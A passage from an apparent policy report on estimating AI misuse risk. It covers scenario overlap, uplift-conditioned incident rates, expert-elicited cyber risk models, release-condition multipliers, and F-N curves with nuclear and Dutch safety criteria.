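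Whatever the method, the allowance for unlisted scenarios should not be a fixed percentage of the listed risk. Suppose a developer expects 0.4 incidents a year from listed scenarios and adds 50% for unlisted ones, for a total of 0.6. It then introduces safeguards aimed only at the listed scenarios, which reduce the listed risk to 0.1. The allowance falls from 0.2 to 0.05, although the developer has done nothing about unlisted attacks. The developer would report a total of 0.15, when the correct total is 0.3. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting the allowance separately and explaining any change in it. Readers can then also compare two developers on the listed scenarios alone.

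### Overlap and dependence

Adding estimates for different scenarios can count the same incident twice. If a developer expects three attacks a year on hospitals and five ransomware attacks on public services, the total looks like eight. But if two of those attacks use ransomware against public hospitals, they belong to both scenarios and the total is six. Carpenter and colleagues note that probabilities can be added only if the events do not overlap. A standard could prevent overlap with a rule for incidents that fit more than one scenario, such as counting each only under the first one listed.

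Scenarios that do not overlap can still have a common cause. If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, gangs targeting hospitals and gangs targeting water companies can both use it. Suppose each kind of attack has a 2% chance of happening once in a year and kills 30 people if it does. The table compares two extreme cases.

| | Attacks unrelated | Attacks always happen in the same year |
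|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one attack in a year | 3.96% | 2% |
| Chance of at least 50 deaths in a year | 0.04% | 2% |

Adding the estimates gives the right number of expected deaths in both cases. It gives a 4% chance of at least one attack, which is nearly right if the attacks are unrelated but twice the true figure if they share a cause. The chance of a year with at least 50 deaths differs by a factor of 50 between the two cases, and it can't be calculated from the two 2% figures alone.

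One solution is to write scenarios that contain more than one disaster, such as the first on Lloyd's compulsory list, a pair of consecutive windstorms on the Atlantic seaboard. Another is to model the common cause. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them, can show a failure of safeguards as a single event that leads to both kinds of attack. Jackson and colleagues compare an approach based on such networks with scenario-based estimation and regard the structure and scope of risk models as open questions.

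### Managing only the listed scenarios

A published list could encourage developers to work on the listed scenarios and neglect the rest. For instance, a company might train its model to refuse requests that resemble the hospital scenario but do little about attacks on water companies. Its reported risk would fall, but some attackers would choose another target.

Nuclear power has had a similar problem. For years, US regulators and reactor designers focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped slowly. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the focus on large breaks at the expense of smaller, more likely failures.

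Lloyd's rules could create a similar incentive. They limit a syndicate's loss before reinsurance in a realistic disaster scenario to 80% of its required capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance to 30%. For syndicates with their own risk models, the limits do not apply to the two scenarios they write themselves. Such a syndicate could reach its limit for Florida windstorms and then take on more of a risk that is not on the list, although other rules may prevent this.

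Regulators can give firms more reason to prepare broadly by changing the scenarios or keeping them secret. An insurer that prepared only for the Newark attack would have gained little when the Treasury switched to Ashburn. According to the LMA, Britain's insurance regulator ran a live exercise in May 2026 in which it revealed a series of shocks over three weeks, including a market downturn and a large cyberattack. For biological risks, secrecy also keeps a detailed attack plan out of public view.

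The Federal Reserve has moved in the other direction. It published its proposed 2026 scenarios for comment, and its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports five responses. The final version had smaller shocks to some securities and commodities, according to a staff memo. The change may well have been an improvement, and consultation can catch mistakes in a scenario, but consultation also gives the firms being tested a say in how hard the test is.

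Outsiders can't check estimates for secret scenarios, and estimates are hard to compare over time if the scenarios keep changing. A reporting standard could therefore combine a fixed public set of scenarios, which every developer estimates for every model, with a few confidential ones that an independent body writes each year and publishes, at least in summary, once the results are in. The public set would need occasional changes as attacks and defences develop. Lloyd's is revising its cyber scenarios while the existing ones remain in use, according to *EMWG*, a note on the work of an LMA committee. If AI developers estimated both the old and new versions of a scenario for the same model, readers could see how much the new wording changed the figures.

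## Turning capability tests into incident rates

Two developers that estimate the same reference scenario still need a shared way to convert test results into a number of incidents. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems will not necessarily succeed in 60% of real attacks, and its score doesn't measure how many people will attempt one.

The missing quantity is the uplift-conditioned incident rate, which is the number of harmful incidents expected in a year, given a stated amount of uplift. If $u$ is the uplift,

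$$\lambda(u) = N(u) \times P(u),$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year and $P$ is the probability that one succeeds, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm. Multiplying the rate by $h$, the harm per success, completes that formula. With subscript 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the baseline, the added harm is

$$\Delta H = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0.$$

Suppose criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year without a model's help, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $2 million. That makes 50 incidents and $100 million of harm a year. With the model, attempts rise to 1,300, the success rate to 6% and the cost per success to $2.2 million, which makes 78 incidents and about $172 million of harm. The increases multiply, so the harm rises by 72% even though no factor rises by more than 30%.

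### How a model changes each factor

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. A model may add attackers by helping people who previously lacked the skill, and it may increase the attempts per attacker by saving existing attackers time. It can also raise the harm per success, for instance by helping a gang attack larger companies that can pay larger ransoms.

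An attack's probability of success usually depends on several steps. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. A model that raises the success rate of one step to 90% brings the total to 11.25%, while a model that raises all four to 60% brings it to about 13%. A test of a single skill can therefore miss a model that helps a little with every step.

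Unlike a probability, the number of attempts has no fixed upper limit. Anterola and colleagues warn that if models could run whole attacks by themselves, the number of attempts might come to depend on the models' capabilities instead of the number of criminals. The factors also influence each other, since a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues leave this effect out of their calculations.

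### Six steps from a test score to a risk estimate

The methodology has six steps, which the researchers developed mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which for cyberattacks could give 560 combinations, and keep the most common, realistic and relevant to AI.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the steps of the attack and the damage.
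3. Estimate every factor without AI, using past incidents and an expert reviewer. To check that a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three.
4. Choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It should be relevant, widely accepted and hard enough that the best models still fail much of it.
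5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the yearly harm.

In the fifth step, the researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask the experts to imagine a model that can solve it more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. An expert might say that a step of an attack succeeds 30% of the time without AI, 35% with a model that can do the easiest task and 60% with a model that can do the hardest. The answers form a table that converts benchmark scores into probabilities. When a developer trains a new model, it can run the benchmark and look up the probability without assembling the experts again. If several developers used the same table, differences between their figures would come from their models' scores,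 not their choice of experts.

The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. The simulation draws one expert at a time and uses that person's answers for every factor, so it never combines one expert's optimistic answers with another's pessimistic ones.

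### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios. The indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

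The researchers invited 43 experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and even that required about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

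The study compared a world without useful AI with two others, one where attackers had the best AI of October 2025 and one where they had an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing, and the AI that could solve every task raised it considerably further. None of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a developer that measured only success rates would miss much of it.

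In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the reduction is an artefact of the method.

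In the ransomware scenario, the risk estimates depended heavily on who made them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. If one developer used human experts and another used simulated ones, the second developer's model could look ten times safer for that reason alone. Some of the human answers were also flawed. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently by ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

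Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have a model's full abilities with no safeguards, but suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets such access. The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average harm, so they are of little use for estimating the chance of an extremely damaging year.

The conversion tables are already going out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, and they rejected the benchmark as an indicator for that reason. Two models that can solve every task get the same probabilities from the table, even if one is far better at hacking. Someone then has to choose a harder test and ask the experts again.

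### The cost of public access

Anterola and colleagues apply the incident-rate formula to cybercrime as a whole. They take their baseline from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, which estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That study scaled up a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals to the whole world, then combined the results with figures for cybersecurity spending. Anterola and colleagues treat the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which were $16.6 billion, as a lower bound.

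They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which makes $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed:

$$5{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4 \text{ million} = \$12 \text{ billion}.$$

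The 60% comes from the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. The same calculation for all ten types gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year. The table groups the types by attacker, from least to most capable. Its last two columns give the multipliers for a model with safety filters and for one that only vetted customers can use.

| Attacks | Baseline harm per year | Added under public access | Multiplier, safety filters | Multiplier, vetted access |
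|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Email fraud, ransomware against small businesses | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.50 | 0.045 |
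| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.45 | 0.090 |

The total covers only the extra attempts. Existing criminals could use the model too, and the general formula for added harm would include their improvement. If every attempt in the first three rows succeeded at the rates assumed for the extra ones, the added harm would be about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues call their total an upper bound, but it could be much too low because it omits this improvement.

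### Multipliers for other release conditions

A release multiplier is the harm under one release condition divided by the harm under public access. Anterola and colleagues build it from five parts:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L.$$

Here $A$ is the share of attackers who can get access, $C$ is the share of the model's capability they can still use, $T$ is how many attempts they can make compared with public access, $D$ is the share of misuse that monitoring misses, and $L$ is an allowance for leaks, such as stolen model weights. Suppose 10% of attackers get in, safeguards leave them half of the capability and half of the attempts, and monitoring misses 20% of the misuse. The product of these four factors is 0.005, and adding 0.001 for leaks gives a multiplier of 0.006, so the harm is 0.6% of what it would be under public access.

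For vetted access, the multiplier rises with the attackers' skill. Amateurs rarely pass an identity check, while a state can set up a company that looks like a legitimate customer. Open weights get a multiplier of 2 for every kind of attack, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Applying the multipliers row by row gives these totals for the three baselines:

| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
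|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To find out how strict access would have to be, Anterola and colleagues take SB 53's threshold of $1 billion as a yearly limit and divide it by the harm under public access:

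$$s_{\max} = \frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{\$67.9 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0147.$$

Safeguards would therefore have to cut exposure, measured by harm rather than number of users, to about 1.5% of the public level. A company that admitted only 1% of its public users could still miss this target if they included most of the organised gangs. The target also depends on the baseline, falling from about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year to about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

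On these figures, vetted access easily meets the target, with about 0.5% of the harm from public access. But Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers and cite no measurements for them. If four times as much misuse got through as they assume, vetted access would add about $1.3 billion a year and miss the target. They describe the 1.5% as a figure for auditors to check and do not claim that any company has achieved it.

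### Testing the result

Most of the added harm comes from the small, common crimes in the first two rows of the table of attacks. AI may help defenders most against these crimes, since large email and cloud companies can spot patterns across millions of attacks. Anterola and colleagues present this as a judgement rather than a measured fact, and they recalculate the total assuming AI defences prevent 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from these crimes. The last four rows below extend their figures.

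| Assumption changed | Added harm under public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Defences prevent 25% of the added common crime | $55.5 billion |
| Defences prevent 50% | $43.1 billion |
| Defences prevent 75% | $30.7 billion |
| Defences prevent all of it | $18.3 billion |
| Baseline is $100 billion, with no help from defences | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline is $100 billion and defences prevent all added common crime | $3.7 billion |
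| The same, with an 8.4% success rate against large companies | $0.6 billion |

The 8.4% in the last row is a second estimate of the success rate, which is 60% in the main calculation. Anterola and colleagues get it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. That scenario concerns small businesses and a different kind of attack, so 8.4% may well be too low. But completing a simulated attack 60% of the time does not mean succeeding against 60% of real companies. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

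Many other inputs are also assumptions. The researchers chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damage for the ten types of attack so that the products would add up to $500 billion. The large share attributed to common crime and the increases in attempts therefore partly reflect their choices.

Their conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year holds across the whole range of baselines, even if defenders stop all the added common crime. It fails only if the lowest baseline is correct, defenders stop all of that crime, and the much lower success rate applies. The conclusion is robust mainly because the $1 billion limit is low. It is 0.2% of $500 billion, so a model would exceed it by making worldwide cybercrime slightly worse.

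The calculation is much less useful for ranking models. It gives $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completed it. The assumptions about common crime are the same for all three models, so the test result accounts for only about a quarter of the Mythos Preview total. The $12 billion gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 comes from four extra successes in ten attempts.

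### Data that could replace the assumptions

Uplift trials could supply better success rates. In these trials, researchers give similar people the same task and let only some of them use the AI model. If 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 12 of 100 succeed with it, the researchers have a direct estimate of the success rates for one step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before using the results as inputs, which would test at least part of the risk model.

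Trials are expensive, however, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to attack real targets. Trials can also measure only models that already exist. But as AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will struggle to learn from real attacks what people can do without it, so trials may become the only source of a baseline.

Incident reports could show how many attacks happen and how often criminals use AI, but the common databases of software flaws do not usually record whether AI played a part. Researchers need to count failed attacks to calculate a success rate, but they know least about these because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Anterola and colleagues hope that the reporting required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 will help.

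Data from insurance claims, ransom payment records and victim surveys could replace the assumed figure for damage per attack. Claims are detailed, but they omit uninsured victims and excluded losses. Surveys reach more people and could also test the forecasts if researchers repeat them with the same questions. An extra $67.9 billion would raise worldwide damage by about 14%. That increase is far too small to detect by comparing two separate estimates that could each be several times too high or too low, but a repeated survey might detect it.

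The release multipliers need evidence from inside the companies. An independent auditor could measure how often:

- people with false identities pass the company's checks
- users get round the model's refusals
- monitoring misses an attack in progress
- criminals take over a legitimate customer's account

The auditor would also have to assess how well the company protects the model's weights. These measurements matter most for comparing developers, because two companies with equally capable models may differ mainly in their safeguards. Outsiders are also least able to make these measurements themselves.

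### Two approaches to modelling

Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario-based method of Murray and colleagues with a proposal from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Researchers behind both methods helped write the comparison. It describes the methods but does not apply them to the same case, so nobody yet knows how much their results would differ.

The scenario-based method follows particular attacks from start to finish and produces a range for yearly damage. It can show which step most limits attackers, and so where a new defence would help. The second proposal starts from a decision, such as whether to pause a release, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed the threshold for that decision. It uses a Bayesian network to connect the relevant conditions, including defences, which the nine cyber models represent in less detail.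 Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks for their calculations, so the approaches differ more in what they describe than in their mathematics.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Network for setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm would these attacks do in a year? | Has the risk crossed a set limit? |
| What it describes | The steps of individual attacks | The conditions that together determine the threat |
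| Main strength | Shows where defences would help most | Includes defences and keeps different kinds of uncertainty apart |
| Main weakness | Misses attacks outside the chosen scenarios | Grows quickly and cannot easily show attackers and defenders reacting to each other |

A network can quickly require more probabilities than experts can estimate. An event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Scenario models reduce the number of estimates needed by treating their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is often good at the others, so its chance of completing all the steps could be higher than separate estimates suggest.

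Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models. Scenario-based totals can help a company choose between two safeguards, even though they omit attacks outside the listed scenarios. If two methods give different estimates of total damage, but safeguard A prevents more damage than safeguard B by both estimates, the company has good reason to start with A. A regulator that wants assurance that a risk is below a limit needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

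Developers' reports are harder to compare if each developer picks its own method. Two companies could publish different figures for equally dangerous models because one followed individual attacks and the other built a network. A reporting standard could require every developer to use one common method, with the same table for converting scores to probabilities, and allow each to add a second estimate using any method. Readers would compare the common figures, and if a developer's two estimates were far apart, they would have reason not to rely heavily on either.

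## Plotting frequency against number of deaths

Once a developer has estimated how often each scenario would happen and how many people it would kill, it can plot all the scenarios on one graph as an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people. Unlike expected deaths, the curve distinguishes frequent small events from rare large ones. A model that causes one death every year and a model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people both have one expected death a year, but their curves are very different.

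### Three scenarios on one graph

Suppose a developer expects three kinds of disaster from a model.

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Yearly frequency of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital network | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.010101 | 0.1 |
| Sabotage of a chemical plant | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000101 | 0.1 |
| Engineered epidemic | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.0 |

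Each point on the curve is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that kill at least N people:

$$F(N) = \sum_{n_i \ge N} f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of scenario $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of deaths. The cumulative figure in the first row includes all three scenarios, because an epidemic that kills a million people also kills at least ten.

The resulting curve is a staircase. It stays at about 1 in 99 up to 10 deaths, then at about 1 in 9,900 up to 1,000 deaths, then at 1 in a million up to a million deaths, where it ends. These are frequencies, so they can exceed 1 for common events, but for rare events they are almost the same as probabilities. For example, a frequency of 0.01 a year means a 0.995% chance of at least one event in a year.

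Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On a linear axis 20 centimetres long and ending at a million deaths, the hospital attack would be 0.002 millimetres from the left edge.

The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of $F(N)$ over every whole number $N$ from 1 upwards, which is 1.2 here. The epidemic contributes 1.0 of that, or 83%, which is another case of a rare extreme accounting for most of an expected value. This is hard to see on the graph because the epidemic is at the curve's lowest point, in the bottom right-hand corner. A developer that publishes a curve should therefore also publish the table behind it.

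### Farmer's limit and the reactor study

F-N curves grew out of nuclear engineers' dissatisfaction with design-basis accidents, the fixed list of accidents that a reactor had to withstand. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 to analyse a whole range of accidents instead, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a line on a graph of probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and designers were to keep every accident below it. He believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to set a stricter limit on large releases.

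Farmer's line set a limit on single accidents, while an F-N curve estimates the combined frequency of accidents. Lindell warned in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities* that people sometimes mistook boundary lines like Farmer's for probability distributions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, made curves of frequency against deaths prominent. A team under Norman Rasmussen at MIT worked out how combinations of component failures could melt a reactor's core, and how many people would die. The study plotted the risk from the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980 as one curve, next to curves for fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes. Non-nuclear accidents and natural disasters appeared about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to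 kill large numbers of people.

The comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the figures for other hazards did not include later deaths. The curve therefore excluded deaths from cancers that would appear decades afterwards. An AI developer would face the same choice about whether to count later deaths when estimating the risk of an epidemic that leaves some survivors with lung damage that eventually kills them. The study did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable and left that decision to society.

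Critics attacked the study for unsound risk comparisons and incomplete data, among other faults. The commission partly rejected it in 1979, after a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that it understated its uncertainty. Wellock explains that its reputation recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers kept the method, but the comparison with other hazards was flawed. Researchers could count past earthquakes, but they had to estimate the frequency of reactor disasters that had never happened. A graph comparing an AI model with earthquakes would have the same flaw.

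### Limits as points and lines

Regulators have used F-N graphs to set societal risk criteria, which are limits on the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. A criterion can be a single point on the graph or a line across it.

Britain's point comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, makes decisions. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that danger just tolerable after improvements.

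The Dutch criterion was a line. For each installation, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill $N$ or more people was not supposed to exceed

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}.$$

The government first developed this limit for filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas, according to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*. It later applied the same limit to all sites covered by the EU's Seveso directive on major industrial accidents, although these sites differ greatly in size and in the cost of making them safer.

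The table shows whether the three-scenario example meets each criterion. It also includes a line from *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites. This line extends the British point to other numbers of deaths, with the allowed frequency falling tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

| Number of deaths or more | Example model | British point | British point extended as a line | Dutch line |
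|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 99 | No limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | No limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | No limit | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| Result | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The model passes the British test because the test limits the curve at only one point. A model with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would also pass, and so would one that killed 49 people every week. The model fails against both lines. Its curve exceeds the extended line by a factor of about 10 at 10 and 1,000 deaths, and by a factor of 100 at a million. It exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of about 1,000 at 10 deaths and a billion at a million.

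Both countries left room for judgment in applying their criteria. HSE described its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Dutch authorities had to justify exceeding their line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains that they also had to justify accepting a risk below it.

*Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the Dutch fire service's national centre of expertise on major industrial hazards, explains that the Netherlands' new Environment and Planning Act no longer requires the curve. Authorities instead use zones around a site where fire, explosion or toxic gas could kill people indoors, though they must still consider the yearly chance of ten or more deaths. The act took effect on 1 January 2024, according to *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2024), a minister's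 letter to the Dutch senate.

Jonkman and colleagues report that Dutch estimates for the same kind of industrial risk could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the analyst's judgement and choice of model. This caused trouble for licensing, so the government prescribed a single risk model that left analysts little room for interpretation. The prescribed model also limited how far analysts could reflect the details of a particular site. AI developers' curves would probably need similar standardisation before anyone could compare them with a common line.

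### What the slope means

Most criterion lines have the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ sets the height of the line and $\alpha$ its slope on logarithmic axes. If $\alpha$ is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and TU Delft calls the line risk neutral. If $\alpha$ is 2, as in the Dutch criterion, the accident must be a hundred times rarer. A steeper line expresses aversion to large accidents, the view that 1,000 deaths in one explosion are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes.

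There is some reason to give large accidents extra weight, since a disaster can shock a whole country as well as overwhelm its hospitals. But with a steep line, that weight grows very quickly as the number of deaths rises. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj counts an accident that kills one person as 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of 2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people then counts as 700 million francs. An accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 7 trillion francs, compared with 7 billion if every death had the same weight.

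AI scenarios extend to much higher death tolls. By the same rule, an epidemic that killed a million people would count as 7 million trillion francs, about 70,000 times the world's yearly income of roughly 100 trillion. The slope was chosen for filling stations and can't have been meant to produce values this large. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents separately instead of including them implicitly in the slope.

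The Dutch government did not apply its aversion to large accidents consistently. Its industrial criterion gave them extra weight, while its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences weighted every death equally, according to *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on the two policies.

### Below the limit but not yet acceptable

An operator may still have to reduce a risk that is below the limit. HSE divides risks into three regions. A risk in the unacceptable region rules out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with a risk in this region for the sake of its benefits, but only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

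In practice, the operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued each death prevented at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices, and mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the benefit where the risk is close to the limit. A safeguard that halved the frequency of the epidemic in the example would prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year, worth £825,000, so the developer might have to spend up to £8.25 million a year on it. A safeguard that halved the frequency of the hospital attacks would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, so the developer might have to spend up to £825,000 a year on it.

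The guidance set the boundary of the broadly acceptable region for societal risk about a hundred times below the intolerable limit. But HSE did not enforce reductions justified only by societal risk. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and to look for larger improvements when they replaced old plant.

Applying this idea to AI would give developers a reason to keep improving a model that had already passed. It would also require them to publish each safeguard's cost and how far it lowers the curve, which is more informative than a pass or fail result.

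### How criterion lines can contradict themselves

A criterion line seems to offer a simple way to compare two hazardous systems, but Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a short example. They score a system by the largest ratio between its curve and the line $C(N)$:

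$$v = \max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)}.$$

The system is tolerable if $v$ is 1 or less. For example, suppose the line is $1/N$. Plant 1 has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years on average, and plant 2 has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years on average. $v = 1$ for both, so each plant is just tolerable.

Now suppose a regulator assesses the two plants as one system, with a combined allowance of $2/N$. Accidents that kill at least 10 people have a frequency of 0.11 a year, and those that kill at least 100 have a frequency of 0.01. The score is

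$$v = \max\left(\frac{0.11 \times 10}{2},\ \frac{0.01 \times 100}{2}\right) = 0.55.$$

Two plants that are only just tolerable when assessed separately are comfortably tolerable when assessed together, although neither has changed. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each plant would fail with a score of 1.5, but the pair would pass with about 0.83. An AI developer with two failing models could exploit this by reporting them as one product line.

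Evans and Verlander also object that comparing a system with a criterion line considers only the worst point on the system's curve. Høj shows that two systems can both be just acceptable under the line $0.01/N$ but have very different expected deaths. A system with a single kind of accident that just touches the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system whose curve follows the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. If the curve followed the line up to the world's population of about eight billion, the system would have about 23 times as many expected deaths as the first.

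The line can even rank two systems in the wrong order, failing the one with fewer expected deaths. An AI model with a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and no other risk, would fail because its risk is twice the line's limit. It would have 0.02 expected deaths a year, less than a third of the 0.075 for the system that passes.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm instead, giving large accidents more weight if society wants that. Average harms add up, so combining two plants or two models cannot change the judgement.

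HSE kept its criterion four years after the critique. It conceded that F-N curves have drawbacks but considered them helpful, if used sensibly, in the absence of much else. This is a partial answer, since an inconsistent line does less damage when it only starts a discussion than when it decides whether a plant may open. HSE later moved closer to Evans and Verlander's position by making expected deaths the preferred measure in its guidance for inspectors, after research had questioned using mathematical formulas to express aversion to large accidents.

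Expected deaths work less well for AI than for accidents with a long record, because they depend so heavily on a guess about the rarest scenario. Most of the curve does not depend on that guess. The inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found comes from using a criterion line to judge whether a risk is acceptable, so it does not affect a curve published without one. The curve is therefore worth reporting even if they are entirely right about the lines.

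### From one site to the whole world

HSE intended its limit for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works or a pipeline, and warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model available in most countries resembles the industrial sites at Canvey Island much less than a dam or a stadium does.

One way to adapt a site limit is to work out what it implies for a whole industry. TU Delft gives a formula that divides a national limit among $N_A$ independent sites:

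$$C = \left(\frac{100\,\beta}{k\sqrt{N_A}}\right)^2.$$

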